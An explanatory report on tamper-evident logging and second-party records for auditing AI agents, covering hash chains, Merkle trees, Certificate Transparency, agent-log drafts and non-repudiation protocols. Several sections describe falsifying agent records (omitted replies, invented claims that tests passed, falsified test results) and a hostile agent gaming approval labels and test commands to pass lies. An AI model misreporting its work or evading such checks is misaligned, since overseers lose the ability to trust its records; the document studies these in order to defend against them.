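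*Agent Flight Recorder* groups an agent's events into batches and posts one 32-byte hash per batch to a public blockchain. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the estimated cost was $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles through Ethereum. At one event a second, a batch of 100 gives the keeper about 100 seconds to rewrite events before their hash is posted. Batches of ten cut that to about ten seconds and raise the estimated cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. These estimates combine computing work measured on a test network with assumed fees, so real prices will vary. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, a negligible difference next to the time taken by a language model call.

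They argue that a blockchain is worth its cost only when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral outsider beforehand. Within one firm, a hash chain and write-once storage are enough, and two firms with an agreed auditor can use something cheaper. Even with a blockchain, the operator can delay posting, so someone has to watch for late batches. Readers also rely on the operator to tell them which blockchain address belongs to the log, so the operator can show two readers different histories by giving them different addresses.

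### Proving one entry without the whole log

To check one entry against h₅, a reader of a hash chain needs every later entry, or at least its hash. This is manageable with five payments but impractical for a busy log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s.

In an eight-entry tree, the keeper hashes each entry to get L₁ to L₈, then hashes these in pairs to get N₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), N₃₄, N₅₆ and N₇₈. Hashing those in pairs gives N₁₋₄ and N₅₋₈, and hashing those two together gives the root, R. Changing any entry changes every hash on the path from it to the root, including R. The keeper signs R together with the number of entries to produce the checkpoint.

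Suppose a supplier has a checkpoint signed by the keeper and wants proof that entry 3, the £900 payment, is in the log. The keeper sends the entry and three hashes, L₄, N₁₂ and N₅₋₈. The supplier computes

1. L₃ = H(e₃)
2. N₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)
3. N₁₋₄ = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)
4. R = H(N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₋₈)

and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. If they match, entry 3 was in the log when the keeper signed. To pass off £90 as £900, the keeper would have to find different data that leads to the same root, which would mean finding two inputs with the same hash. The supplier learns nothing about the other payments except a few hashes, which is useful when they belong to other suppliers. (In practice, each payment entry also needs a long random number, since otherwise anyone could guess small amounts and test the guesses.)

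This proof, called an inclusion proof, grows with the height of the tree, which increases by one each time the log doubles. A log of a million entries needs about 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In Crosby and Wallach's estimate for a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that it contained a randomly chosen event, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing.

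The keeper must also show that today's log still begins with yesterday's. Suppose yesterday's checkpoint covered six entries and today's covers eight. Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of this kind, computes the six-entry root as H(N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₆). The keeper sends N₁₋₄, N₅₆ and N₇₈, and the reader checks two things:

- H(N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₆) equals yesterday's root.
- H(N₁₋₄ ‖ H(N₅₆ ‖ N₇₈)) equals today's root.

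The same two hashes, N₁₋₄ and N₅₆, appear in both calculations, so the first six entries must be the same in both logs. This is a consistency proof. A keeper who changed entry 3 overnight can't produce a set of hashes that passes both checks. The reader doesn't need to see any entries, and can discard yesterday's checkpoint afterwards.

Proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a keeper knows nobody will check a new entry or checkpoint, the keeper can tamper with it without being caught. In their design, the clients who submit entries therefore pass every new checkpoint to auditors immediately, since a client who waited could later help the keeper roll the log back. The design still relies on at least one auditor being incorruptible.

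### Two histories for two readers

A keeper can pass every check so far and still deceive both of its readers. It shows the auditor a tree with the £900 payment and the supplier a tree without it. Each tree grows consistently from day to day, and every inclusion and consistency proof is correct. This is called a split view, and neither reader can detect it alone. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree detected any of the ten forked logs. The full system detected all ten by comparing them with roots already on the blockchain.

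The readers can catch a split view by comparing checkpoints. If the supplier and the auditor both hold signed checkpoints for eight entries and the roots differ, the keeper has signed two incompatible histories, and any third party can verify both signatures. The lieutenants could expose a commander in the same way by comparing his signed orders. If the checkpoints cover different numbers of entries, the readers ask for a consistency proof between them, which the keeper can't produce if the histories conflict.

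But a supplier and an auditor may not know about each other. Witnesses solve this by comparing checkpoints in advance. When the keeper presents a new checkpoint, each witness requires a proof that it is consistent with the last one that witness signed for the log, and signs only if the proof is correct. A witness stores just one root hash and one tree size per log, and it never sees the entries. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

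The required number of signatures, or quorum, determines how many dishonest witnesses a keeper needs to show two versions of the log. With five witnesses and three signatures required, the keeper can get A, B and C to sign one history and C, D and E to sign the other. Only C signs both, so one dishonest witness is enough. With four signatures required, A, B, C and D could sign one history and B, C, D and E the other, so B, C and D must all be dishonest. In general, any two groups of k witnesses out of n share at least 2k − n members, so the keeper needs at least that many dishonest witnesses.

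| Signatures required, out of 5 | Witnesses who must sign both histories | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring more signatures makes a split view harder but an outage more likely, because the log can't issue an acceptable checkpoint when too many witnesses are offline. If up to m witnesses may misbehave, by signing both histories or refusing to sign, then 2k − n must be greater than m and k can be at most n − m. Both conditions can hold only if there are at least 3m + 1 witnesses. This is the same limit Lamport and his co-authors found for generals with unsigned messages, because a witness that signs both histories acts like a traitorous general.

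The arithmetic assumes that everyone uses the same list of five. If the supplier trusts witnesses A to E and the auditor trusts F to J, the two groups have no witness in common. The arithmetic also assumes that the witnesses are independent, so five run by one company should count as one. A witness can also sign both histories by accident, for instance if its disk is restored from an old backup that lacks the newer checkpoint.

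### Certificate Transparency

The breach at DigiNotar showed the danger of only the certificate authority knowing what it had signed. DigiNotar detected the intruders in July 2011, revoked the false certificates it found, and did not warn the browser makers. It had missed a certificate for Google's domains, which remained usable until late August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google used.

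Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure it had found them all. DigiNotar had generally kept its logs on the servers that the intruders controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. Its report concluded that a lack of suspicious entries did not prove that nothing had happened.

Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a specification for Certificate Transparency in 2013. It asks certificate authorities to put certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, where the owner of a domain can look for any that it didn't request. An authority submits a new certificate to several logs, and each returns a signed promise to include it within a set time, traditionally 24 hours. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have refused new certificates that lack promises from at least two logs, and Firefox began doing the same in 2025. An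 authority can still issue a false certificate, but the main browsers will reject it unless the authority publishes it.

With an outside record, others can correct a party's account of its own conduct. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com it had never requested. Thawte, a brand owned by Symantec, had issued it during testing. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec's next count added 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered. After further problems, the browsers stopped accepting Symantec's certificates altogether in 2018.

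The system works less well when nobody reads the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without permission. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs its own monitoring service, learned of them only when others reported them in September 2025.

The logs themselves can fail too. In 2021, a single flipped bit, probably from a hardware fault, left an entry in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log that didn't match the signed root. DigiCert couldn't repair the log without breaking its earlier commitments, so the log had to stop taking new certificates. An accidental error like this fails the same cryptographic check as a forgery, and browsers applied the same rules to both.

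Newer logs are simpler than the first generation. They publish the tree as ordinary files that anyone can copy and cache, which makes them cheaper to run and easier to read. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, announced in 2025 that it would shut its older logs by the end of February 2026. A log that runs Sunlight, a widely used program for the newer type, adds a certificate to the tree before it signs the promise to include it. This removes the period in which a dishonest operator could make that promise and then leave the certificate out.

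Defenses against split views remain weaker than those against rewriting. The original designers expected browsers and websites to exchange checkpoints, but this could reveal which sites a person visits, and the practice never became common. Instead, some Chrome users' browsers send Google a sample of the promises they receive, and Google compares them with the logs. This probably catches large-scale deception, but it relies on Google and might miss an attack on a few people. Requiring promises from two log operators also helps, because both would have to hide the same certificate.

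Several smaller transparency logs, including some for software releases, use outside witnesses and quorums, but browsers still do not require witness signatures for certificate logs. A planned replacement, Merkle Tree Certificates, might change this. In a trial that Google and Cloudflare announced in October 2025, each certificate comes with an inclusion proof and signatures from parties that check the log.

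### Drafts for agent logs

A certificate log takes only certificates, but the method works for any signed statement. The Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group is generalising it at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes most internet protocols. In the group's design, an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration rules, adds it to an append-only log, and returns a signed proof of inclusion, called a receipt. The receipt shows that the service logged the statement, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true.

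*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts SCITT to AI agents. The agent's operator issues a signed record of each important action, and an independent custodian runs the log. This division suits disputes between a supplier and an operator because the operator can't later withdraw what it submitted, although it still decides what to submit.

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, define a common format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning, with a signed envelope around the whole record. They acknowledge that nobody can detect a change made before signing, and they tell implementers to sign only when the conversation ends or at defined checkpoints, so the keeper can edit the record freely until then. The signer also supplies the timestamps. They recommend registering the record with a transparency service, which gives independent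 evidence of when it existed, because a signer can later claim that the key was stolen.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the draft closest to a complete agent log. Each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the previous one, and a closing record contains a hash over the whole session. Signatures are optional. The draft recommends storing the session hash in a separate append-only system but doesn't require it, so a keeper can comply fully and still rewrite the whole log.

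Two of the draft's other rules look weak against a hostile keeper. If an agent stops without a closing record, the draft treats the session as orphaned and suggests that a monitoring system add a closing record marked as a crash. A keeper who cuts off the last ten entries can therefore have the gap recorded as a crash. The draft also requires the agent's side to log a refusal before the blocked action would have run, so that the record can serve as evidence that a control worked. But the keeper fills in the field that states the order, so without an outside timestamp, a refusal logged a week later looks the same as one logged in time.

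Sharif prefers a recorder separate from the agent, arguing that such a recorder has no incentive to omit anything. This is plausible if an outside company runs the gateway but wrong if the operator runs it, since the operator may have the strongest incentive to omit things.

None of these drafts is binding. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. Each draft carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. Emirdag's lapses on 15 October 2026 and Sharif's on 19 February 2027. The first version of Birkholz and colleagues' draft lapsed on 29 August 2026. The second, dated two days later, still cites the SCITT architecture as a draft. Sharif's is marked "Standards Track", the status its author hopes it will reach. Sharif's draft also gives August 2026 as the start of the EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems,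 but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), that date has since moved to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

A supplier or insurer who wants a log that the operator can't rewrite therefore has to require it by contract. If the contract asks only for "a tamper-evident log", they would get a hash chain on the operator's own disk, which the operator could rewrite. The contract needs to specify who holds the checkpoints, how often the operator must send them, and how many witnesses must sign.

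## Getting a record that the participant does not write

Hash chains, signatures and witnessed checkpoints protect only the entries that reach the log, so they cannot reveal the £900 payment that the harness never logged. A supplier can find that payment only by asking somebody else who saw it.

In this case the bank also kept a record. Dai and colleagues call a party like the bank a second writer, because it records the same events separately and the first writer can't control it. Agent software is rarely set up with a second writer.

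### What agent software records today

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it. One of those three adds a checksum, which the framework also computes. The other thirteen have no append-only log.

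A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the audit and also found no such record. People re-judged some of the first model's other verdicts, but not this one. The audit leaves out closed-source products such as Claude Code.

The 28 falsified runs mentioned earlier, whose hash chains all verified, came from aider, a coding tool. In 14 runs, the researchers made aider leave the model's first reply out of its record. In the other 14, they made it add a claim that the model had re-run all the tests and they had passed.

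Records can also lose events when nobody is tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, or included an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejected the reply, asked the model to try again, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Across 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, nearly all for these two reasons. The rejected calls never ran, but an investigator who wanted to know what the model had tried to do couldn't tell from the record that anything was missing.

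### What a careful reader misses

A good investigator might still notice that a record looks wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks, with up to seven minutes per run. They used Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in all five harnesses, and GPT-5.5 in three. They then had three models read the records of the Claude runs and answer questions about them.

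The readers named the software fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. They were much worse at judging the record itself. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one entry in each copy. They refined these changes until a model given both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the false one. Each reader then saw one version at a time.

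| Reader | Altered records called altered | Honest records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five honest records as altered. An auditor who acted on its results would accuse many honest operators.

Missing entries were especially hard to spot. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude said no for 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply and for 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14, but it also rejected 11 of 14 honest ones. The invented claim about tests was easier to spot because the record contained no test output to go with it, and Claude flagged all 14 cases. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented claim as the agent's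 own report in all 14 answers, without flagging it as false.

The readers also had to say which of the passages they quoted rested on something other than the agent's own words, and they overstated the share of such passages by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. Telling a model to believe only the corroborated parts of a record would therefore not help much.

### Reconciling two records

Accountants reconcile two records of the same events by matching the entries one by one and explaining any that are left over on either side. The table compares the harness's log for one day with the bank's list of debits.

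| Harness's log | Bank's list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| £40 to Acme | £40 to Acme | The entries match |
| No entry | £900 to Birch | The log leaves out a payment |
| £60 to Cole | £600 to Cole | Someone changed the amount |
| £25 to Dunn | No entry | The log invents a payment, or the bank has not processed it yet |
| £40 to Acme again | No entry | The log repeats a genuine payment |

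Comparing the records in only one direction misses some of these problems. Looking up each of the bank's debits in the log finds the missing £900 but not the invented £25, while looking up each log entry in the bank's list finds the £25 but not the £900. Either lookup finds the changed amount. The repeated £40 is the easiest to miss, because a careless check can match both log entries to the same £40 debit to Acme. Each debit should count as a match for only one entry.

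The two sides need to agree on a cut-off time before comparing records, because a payment that the agent sends late on Friday may not reach the bank's list until Monday. Both also need to record the same identifier for each payment, such as a payment reference, to distinguish two £40 payments to the same supplier. Even then, a mismatch doesn't reveal which record is wrong, and reconciling one bank account can't reveal a payment made from another.

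### A ledger outside the harness

Most of what an agent does never reaches a bank, so Dai and colleagues built a second record for their coding agents. A harness has to call the model and act on its machine, so they placed a recorder at each of these points. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, copied every request to the model and every reply. Another recorder logged every process that started and every file that changed on the machine. Both wrote to a hash-chained ledger that the harness could not edit, and a public service timestamped the ledger's latest hash.

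The researchers then compared the ledger with the harness's record. They split each into units, each consisting of one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call or one tool output, and matched the units word for word. Units found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and those found only in the record had been invented or changed. Each record format needed its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, and some rules needed exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

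On the 28 false aider records, the comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented claims. A harder test used the DeepSeek runs, whose records the researchers had not used to write the splitting rules. The comparison checked one record at a time, as an auditor would, and found 109 of 115 alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed entries and 38 of 43 inventions. It also raised false alarms on 37 of the 115 honest records under the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand. Further exemptions reduced that to one, but the researchers had written some of those after reading the records.

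For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers therefore fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries raised no alarm on any of the 84 honest records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those records, from which SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. The lack of false alarms was not simply due to lax rules, because all 199 honest records from the last two tests raised an alarm when the researchers compared them with the ledger of a different task.

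They also gave a model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to get one invented entry past the check in each of 100 records. The check caught all 65 entries in which the model wrote something new, but missed all 35 in which it repeated a sentence that the agent really had produced, as with the repeated £40 to Acme. The original check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not whether another entry had already used it. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

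### Lies that reach the ledger

A second record is less useful if the writer of the first can supply it with the same false information. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness change failing test results to passing ones before either the model or the record received them. The harness then sent the false results to the model in its next request, so the proxy copied them into the ledger. A comparison of the record with the proxy's copy would have shown no discrepancy.

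The recorder on the machine gave the lie away. A test program that fails returns a different exit code, a number that tells the operating system how it finished, and the recorder had logged the real one. The check flagged all 11 runs in which there had been a failing result to falsify, and none of 14 honest ones. In most of the runs the model fixed the fault anyway. In the two where it didn't, Claude correctly judged from the harness's record alone that the fault remained. Given the ledger as well, it changed its mind and said the model had fixed it. Two runs are very few, but the mistake is a natural one, because the false result now appeared in what looked like two sources. (They had a single origin, a problem that affects other kinds of evidence too.)

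The operator is a bigger threat to this design than the harness. Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the recorders is honest. The ledger's database refuses edits from the harness, but its owner can disable that protection and rewrite every entry. An external timestamp limits such rewriting for entries that already have one, but it can't stop the operator from omitting events as they happen.

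The model provider has its own copy of the model calls, which the operator can't rewrite. The researchers asked the provider for its stored copies of all 708 calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one was identical to the ledger's. This is strong evidence that nobody had edited those calls. But the researchers requested each call by its identifier, so they would have missed any call that the operator had kept out of the ledger. To detect hidden calls, an auditor would need the provider's complete list of calls for the account, and some assurance that the operator had no other account. The provider also may not keep every call. In later runs with two other harnesses, it returned copies of 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other.

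Some gaps remain even with honest operators. A run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so it doesn't pass through the proxy, and the machine's recorder has only the exit code. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in that final output. The check also doesn't cover the prompts that a harness writes. All the evidence comes from short coding tasks under one operator. An agent that runs for weeks and deals with dozens of outside companies would have far more traffic to reconcile, much of it on machines where nobody can install a recorder.

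### Four places for a second writer

The proxy and the process log are two of at least four places where a second writer can sit.

| Place | What it records | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Requests and replies that pass through it | Anything that takes another route | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Operating system | Processes, file changes and connections on one machine | Work on other machines, and often the content of a message | Anyone with administrator rights |
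| Receiving service | The request as it arrived, and what the service did | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The service |
| Model provider | Text sent to and from the model on one account | Whether an action took place, and calls to other models | The provider |

The best place to keep a record depends on the claim being checked. Bank records are the best evidence of a payment, and operating system records are the best evidence that a test program ran. The model provider is well placed to establish what the model read before it decided to pay, but can't confirm that money moved. The recorder's independence from the operator matters as much as what it can observe. The operator usually runs the operating system, so records kept there protect mainly against a misbehaving agent or a faulty harness. The provider and the bank are separate companies, so their records are much more useful to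 a supplier who doubts the operator.

A gateway's record is complete only if all traffic has to pass through the gateway. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues put each harness in a closed network whose only exit was the proxy, and no connection left by another path. An operator can do the same for its agents, but it can also open a second exit at any time. A supplier who relies on the operator's gateway therefore has to trust that the operator hasn't opened one, or inspect the network.

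Shared accounts cause trouble at all four places, because the record shows which login sent a request but not which agent or person. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes giving each agent its own short-lived credential and having every service tie its records to that credential. In this design, the user, the agent and the service each keep their own records, and the service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent describes it. A shared identifier passed along with each request lets an auditor combine the three sets of records.

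That identifier can travel inside a signed access token or in an ordinary message header. The token is safer because a hostile agent could easily change the header. The proposal is an early Internet-Draft that expires on 19 November 2026 unless someone renews it, and it leaves most of the formats to later documents. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture doesn't solve two problems: a service may refuse to record what happened, and an operator may collude with everyone else involved.

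### Receipts that the service signs

A bank statement works as a second record, but a supplier who gets it from the operator may wonder whether the operator edited it. In Figuera's design, Sello, the service signs a receipt for each request and publishes it where the operator can't remove it. Suppose a company owns an agent that pays its invoices and hires an outside operator to run it. The £900 payment would go as follows.

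1. The agent sends the bank its payment request along with a signed authorization token. The token contains the owner's public encryption key and can name the logs that the owner uses.
2. The bank checks the token's signature and takes the owner's key from it. The agent can't swap in another key without breaking the signature.
3. The bank makes the payment or refuses it.
4. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
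5. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the result with its own key.
6. It sends the signed receipt to a public log with outside witnesses, which returns a proof of inclusion.
7. The owner later searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the inclusion proof and the bank's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

Making a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to reach the log. Each receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte.

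The receipt contains a hash of the request, not the request itself. If the operator falsely claims that the payment was £90, the owner can hash the request the operator hands over and see that it doesn't match the receipt. But if the operator hands over nothing, the owner learns only that some payment took place, unless the bank chose to add the amount. The owner also has to trust whoever issues the tokens, because an operator that issued its own could put its own key in them, and then only the operator could read the receipts.

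Suppliers get less from this than owners do, because they can't decrypt the receipts. The outer layer isn't encrypted, so a supplier that knows the token's hash could count the receipts the bank had signed for that token. To read their contents, the supplier would have to ask the owner, who may be the party it is suing.

Figuera's assumption that at least one service is honest helps only with events that the honest service observed. An honest weather service can't expose a bank that issues false receipts. When several services take part in an action, such as a shop, a bank and a delivery company, a false receipt from one is noticeable because the others have no matching records. Figuera presents this as an extra defence without a formal guarantee. For an action that involves a single service, the assumption means trusting that service.

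An owner who fears that the log's operator is omitting receipts from search results could download the whole log, or have services send each receipt to several logs and search them all. Neither method would reveal actions for which no service issued a receipt.

The main obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Signing receipts takes some effort and creates evidence that someone may later use against the service, while most of the benefit goes to the agent's owner. A law might require receipts, or payment networks might refuse to settle transactions without them. Until then, a supplier or auditor will mostly have to work with records that services already keep for their own purposes, such as bank statements, delivery logs and itemised bills, and should get them directly from the service.

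### Parties that check one another

Only the receiving side signs in Sello, whereas both sides sign in PeerReview, which Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published in 2007. They designed it for systems of many computers under different owners, any of which might misbehave. Dai and colleagues build on PeerReview, among other works.

Every computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. Before the agent's machine sends the bank a payment request, it logs the request and attaches a signed copy of its log's latest hash. The bank logs the request too, and returns an acknowledgement with a signed hash of its own log. Each side now holds the other's signature on a log that includes the message. If the agent's machine later produces a log without the £900 request, the bank can show the signed hash, which matches only a log that contains the request.

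PeerReview also assigns each computer a group of others, called witnesses, which do much more than the checkpoint witnesses described earlier. They gather the signed hashes the computer has given to others, demand its log, and check that all the hashes belong to one history. They then feed the logged inputs into a clean copy of the computer's software and compare the outputs. If the software would have sent £90 and the log shows £900, the witnesses have evidence of a fault that anyone can verify. If a computer doesn't hand over its log, they can only suspect it until it answers, because they can't tell a refusal from a broken connection.

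This needs at least one honest witness for every machine. It also needs software that always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model often gives different replies to the same prompt. A designer could instead treat the model's replies as inputs, check them against the provider's copies, and replay only the harness. The replay would show whether the harness carried out the model's instructions, but not whether the model's choice was sensible.

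Two parties that collude can still keep a message between them out of both logs. PeerReview can expose them only if the message affects what they send to an honest party. Most services that agents use today don't log or sign this way, so PeerReview faces the same adoption problem as receipts and requires more work from everyone.

### Numbering each channel

Reconciliation needs both records, but if entries are numbered, a reader can notice a missing one before seeing the second record. *HANSARD* places recorders outside the agents' control at five points: where an agent calls a model, calls a tool, messages another agent, writes to shared memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers the entries on each channel separately, links them in a hash chain, and publishes its latest hash to an append-only log. If tool call 44 arrives without number 43, an alarm can go off immediately.

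The numbers make it possible to detect an entry that a storage company deleted, but not one that the recorder never numbered. *HANSARD* concedes that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder within one organisation. It relies on recorders at other organisations to hold entries that conflict with the dishonest recorder's, and requires their agreement before a finding may name the person or company responsible.

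The numbers also cover only channels that somebody watches. An agent might pass a message to another agent by changing a shared file's name, or reach a service through a connection that nobody listed. *HANSARD* therefore requires the operator to sign and publish, before the system starts, a list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it doesn't. This list is worth asking for even without the rest of the architecture, because after an incident it separates records that the operator never promised to keep from records that have disappeared. A dishonest operator could still leave a channel off the list altogether. Nobody has built the architecture or measured the overhead of recording at all five points in a busy system.

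### Messages that carry their evidence

So far, an auditor has consulted the second record afterwards, but an agent that receives a request from another agent has to decide immediately. Suppose one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order, and adds that Alice approved the refund and that the refund software passed its tests. The receiving agent can check who sent the message, but this doesn't help if the sender is lying or following a planted instruction.

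*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol in which the message includes proof of such claims. The sending agent's tool calls go through a signer, a separate service that decides whether to allow each call and records it in a Merkle-tree log that the agent can't edit. For calls that matter, another program runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer. The agent attaches the log entries that support each claim to its message, with inclusion proofs. The receiver checks them and marks each claim proven, unproven or failed. It can't mark a claim proven if the only evidence is the agent's own report.

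Checking whether an entry supports a claim proved harder than signing the entry. Agents name their own calls, so a hostile agent could name a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and present her approval as covering the refund. Ghosh therefore requires three linked entries: Alice's approval, the request she answered, and the signer's entry for the call that led to that request. A schema can also require a check that the approval covers the refund in question. Test results had a similar loophole. A command can run the tests and then report success even if they failed, so the protocol rejects commands that combine the tests with anything else. It can't reject every trick, because some test programs also report success when told to run no tests. The receiver therefore has to keep its own list of commands it will accept as evidence.

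On a benchmark of 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies, the protocol accepted 10 of the 712, rejected 626 and marked the other 76 as unproven. A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712 because it has no way to check such claims. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so the protocol might accept more lies if someone else wrote them. All ten lies it accepted relied on evidence that was true but out of date. The sender cited a test run that had passed, but the code had since changed and the tests now failed.

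Ghosh allows a deployment to run the signer under a separate user account, on a separate machine or in a separate organisation. A separate account keeps the agent out, but the operator still controls both the agent and the signer, so a supplier should treat the signer's entries as the operator's own claims. For the supplier, only a signer in another organisation counts as a second writer.

The sender also picks which entries to attach. It can prove that Alice approved this refund, but the receiver can't tell from the message whether the agent has already used the same approval for three others. To check, somebody has to get the full list of refunds from the payment company and compare it with the approvals.

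## Signatures that stand when the signer denies the act

A bank's list of debits can show a supplier that £900 left the operator's account, but the operator may claim it never requested the payment and the bank made a mistake. If the bank can produce a request with the operator's digital signature, that denial is much harder to believe. Security engineers call this property non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny an act to a third party judging the evidence.

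### What a valid signature shows

When the bank checks the signature on a request to pay Birch £900, the mathematics shows that someone used a particular private key on exactly those bytes. People usually infer much more, for example that the operator's finance director meant to pay Birch £900. That conclusion needs four further facts:

- The key belonged to the operator.
- Someone with authority used it.
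- That person saw the same request that the bank received.
- They meant to be bound by it, and nobody had tricked or threatened them.

Any of these can be false while the signature remains valid. The first was false for DigiNotar's fraudulent certificates, which tied Google's addresses to keys Google had never held.

A message authentication code doesn't prove to an outsider which party made it. Suppose the operator and the bank share a secret key, and the operator uses it to tag a payment request. The bank knows it didn't make the tag, so it can conclude that the operator did and safely pay. A judge can't draw that conclusion, because the bank could have invented the request and tagged it with the same key.

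Many online services, including the payment company Stripe, authenticate their automatic notices with shared keys. A supplier should therefore give little weight to such a notice if it comes from the operator, who has the key and could have forged it. API keys, the secret strings that many agents send with each request, have a similar weakness. The service receives the whole string every time and could use it to forge requests.

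A message can give rise to several disputes, each of which needs different evidence.

| Evidence of | Who signs it | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The sender | The sender sent this message |
| Submission | The delivery service | The service accepted the message for sending |
| Delivery | The delivery service | The service passed the message to the recipient |
| Receipt | The recipient | The recipient got the message |

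These names vary. McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, quote a draft international guideline that calls the delivery service's evidence "transport" and uses "delivery" for proof that the recipient received the message and recognised its content. A contract that promises proof of delivery should specify which kind.

### Exchanging an order for a receipt

Suppose the agent orders 100 boxes of paper from Birch for £900. Birch wants evidence of origin and the agent wants evidence of receipt, but one of them has to sign first. If the agent sends a signed order and Birch never replies, Birch can prove there was an order, but the agent can't prove that Birch received it. Birch can then wait to see what happens to the price of paper. If the price falls, it produces the order and demands £900, and if the price rises, it says no order arrived. If Birch signed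 first instead, the agent could keep a receipt for an order it never sent.

Jianying Zhou and Dieter Gollmann solved this in *A fair non-repudiation protocol* (1996) with a trusted third party that handles only a key. The agent encrypts the order M with a fresh key K to get C, and picks a label L for the exchange. The protocol has five steps.

1. The agent sends Birch L and C, with its signature on them and on Birch's name.
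2. Birch returns its signature on L, C and the agent's name.
3. The agent sends the third party L and K, with its signature on them and on Birch's name.
4. The third party signs a confirmation containing both names, L and K, and publishes it. Birch collects the confirmation and decrypts the order.
5. The agent collects the same confirmation.

To prove that the agent placed the order, Birch gives a judge M, C, K, L, the agent's signature from step 1 and the third party's confirmation. The judge verifies both signatures and checks that K decrypts C to M. The agent proves receipt the same way, using Birch's signature from step 2.

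| Last step completed | What the agent can prove | What Birch can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The agent sent an encrypted file |
| 2 | Birch received an encrypted file | The agent sent an encrypted file |
| 3, and the third party publishes | Birch could read the order | The agent sent the order |

Neither side gains by stopping early, because the agent must release the key to get its confirmation, and Birch must sign for the order before it can read it.

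In *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, Bella and Paulson checked this reasoning with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their model allowed any number of participants to run several exchanges at once and abandon them at any point. They noted that the agent gets a slightly weaker guarantee than Birch, because the agent's evidence shows only that Birch could have fetched the key. Birch also signs before it can read the order, so its signature can't count as acceptance of the terms.

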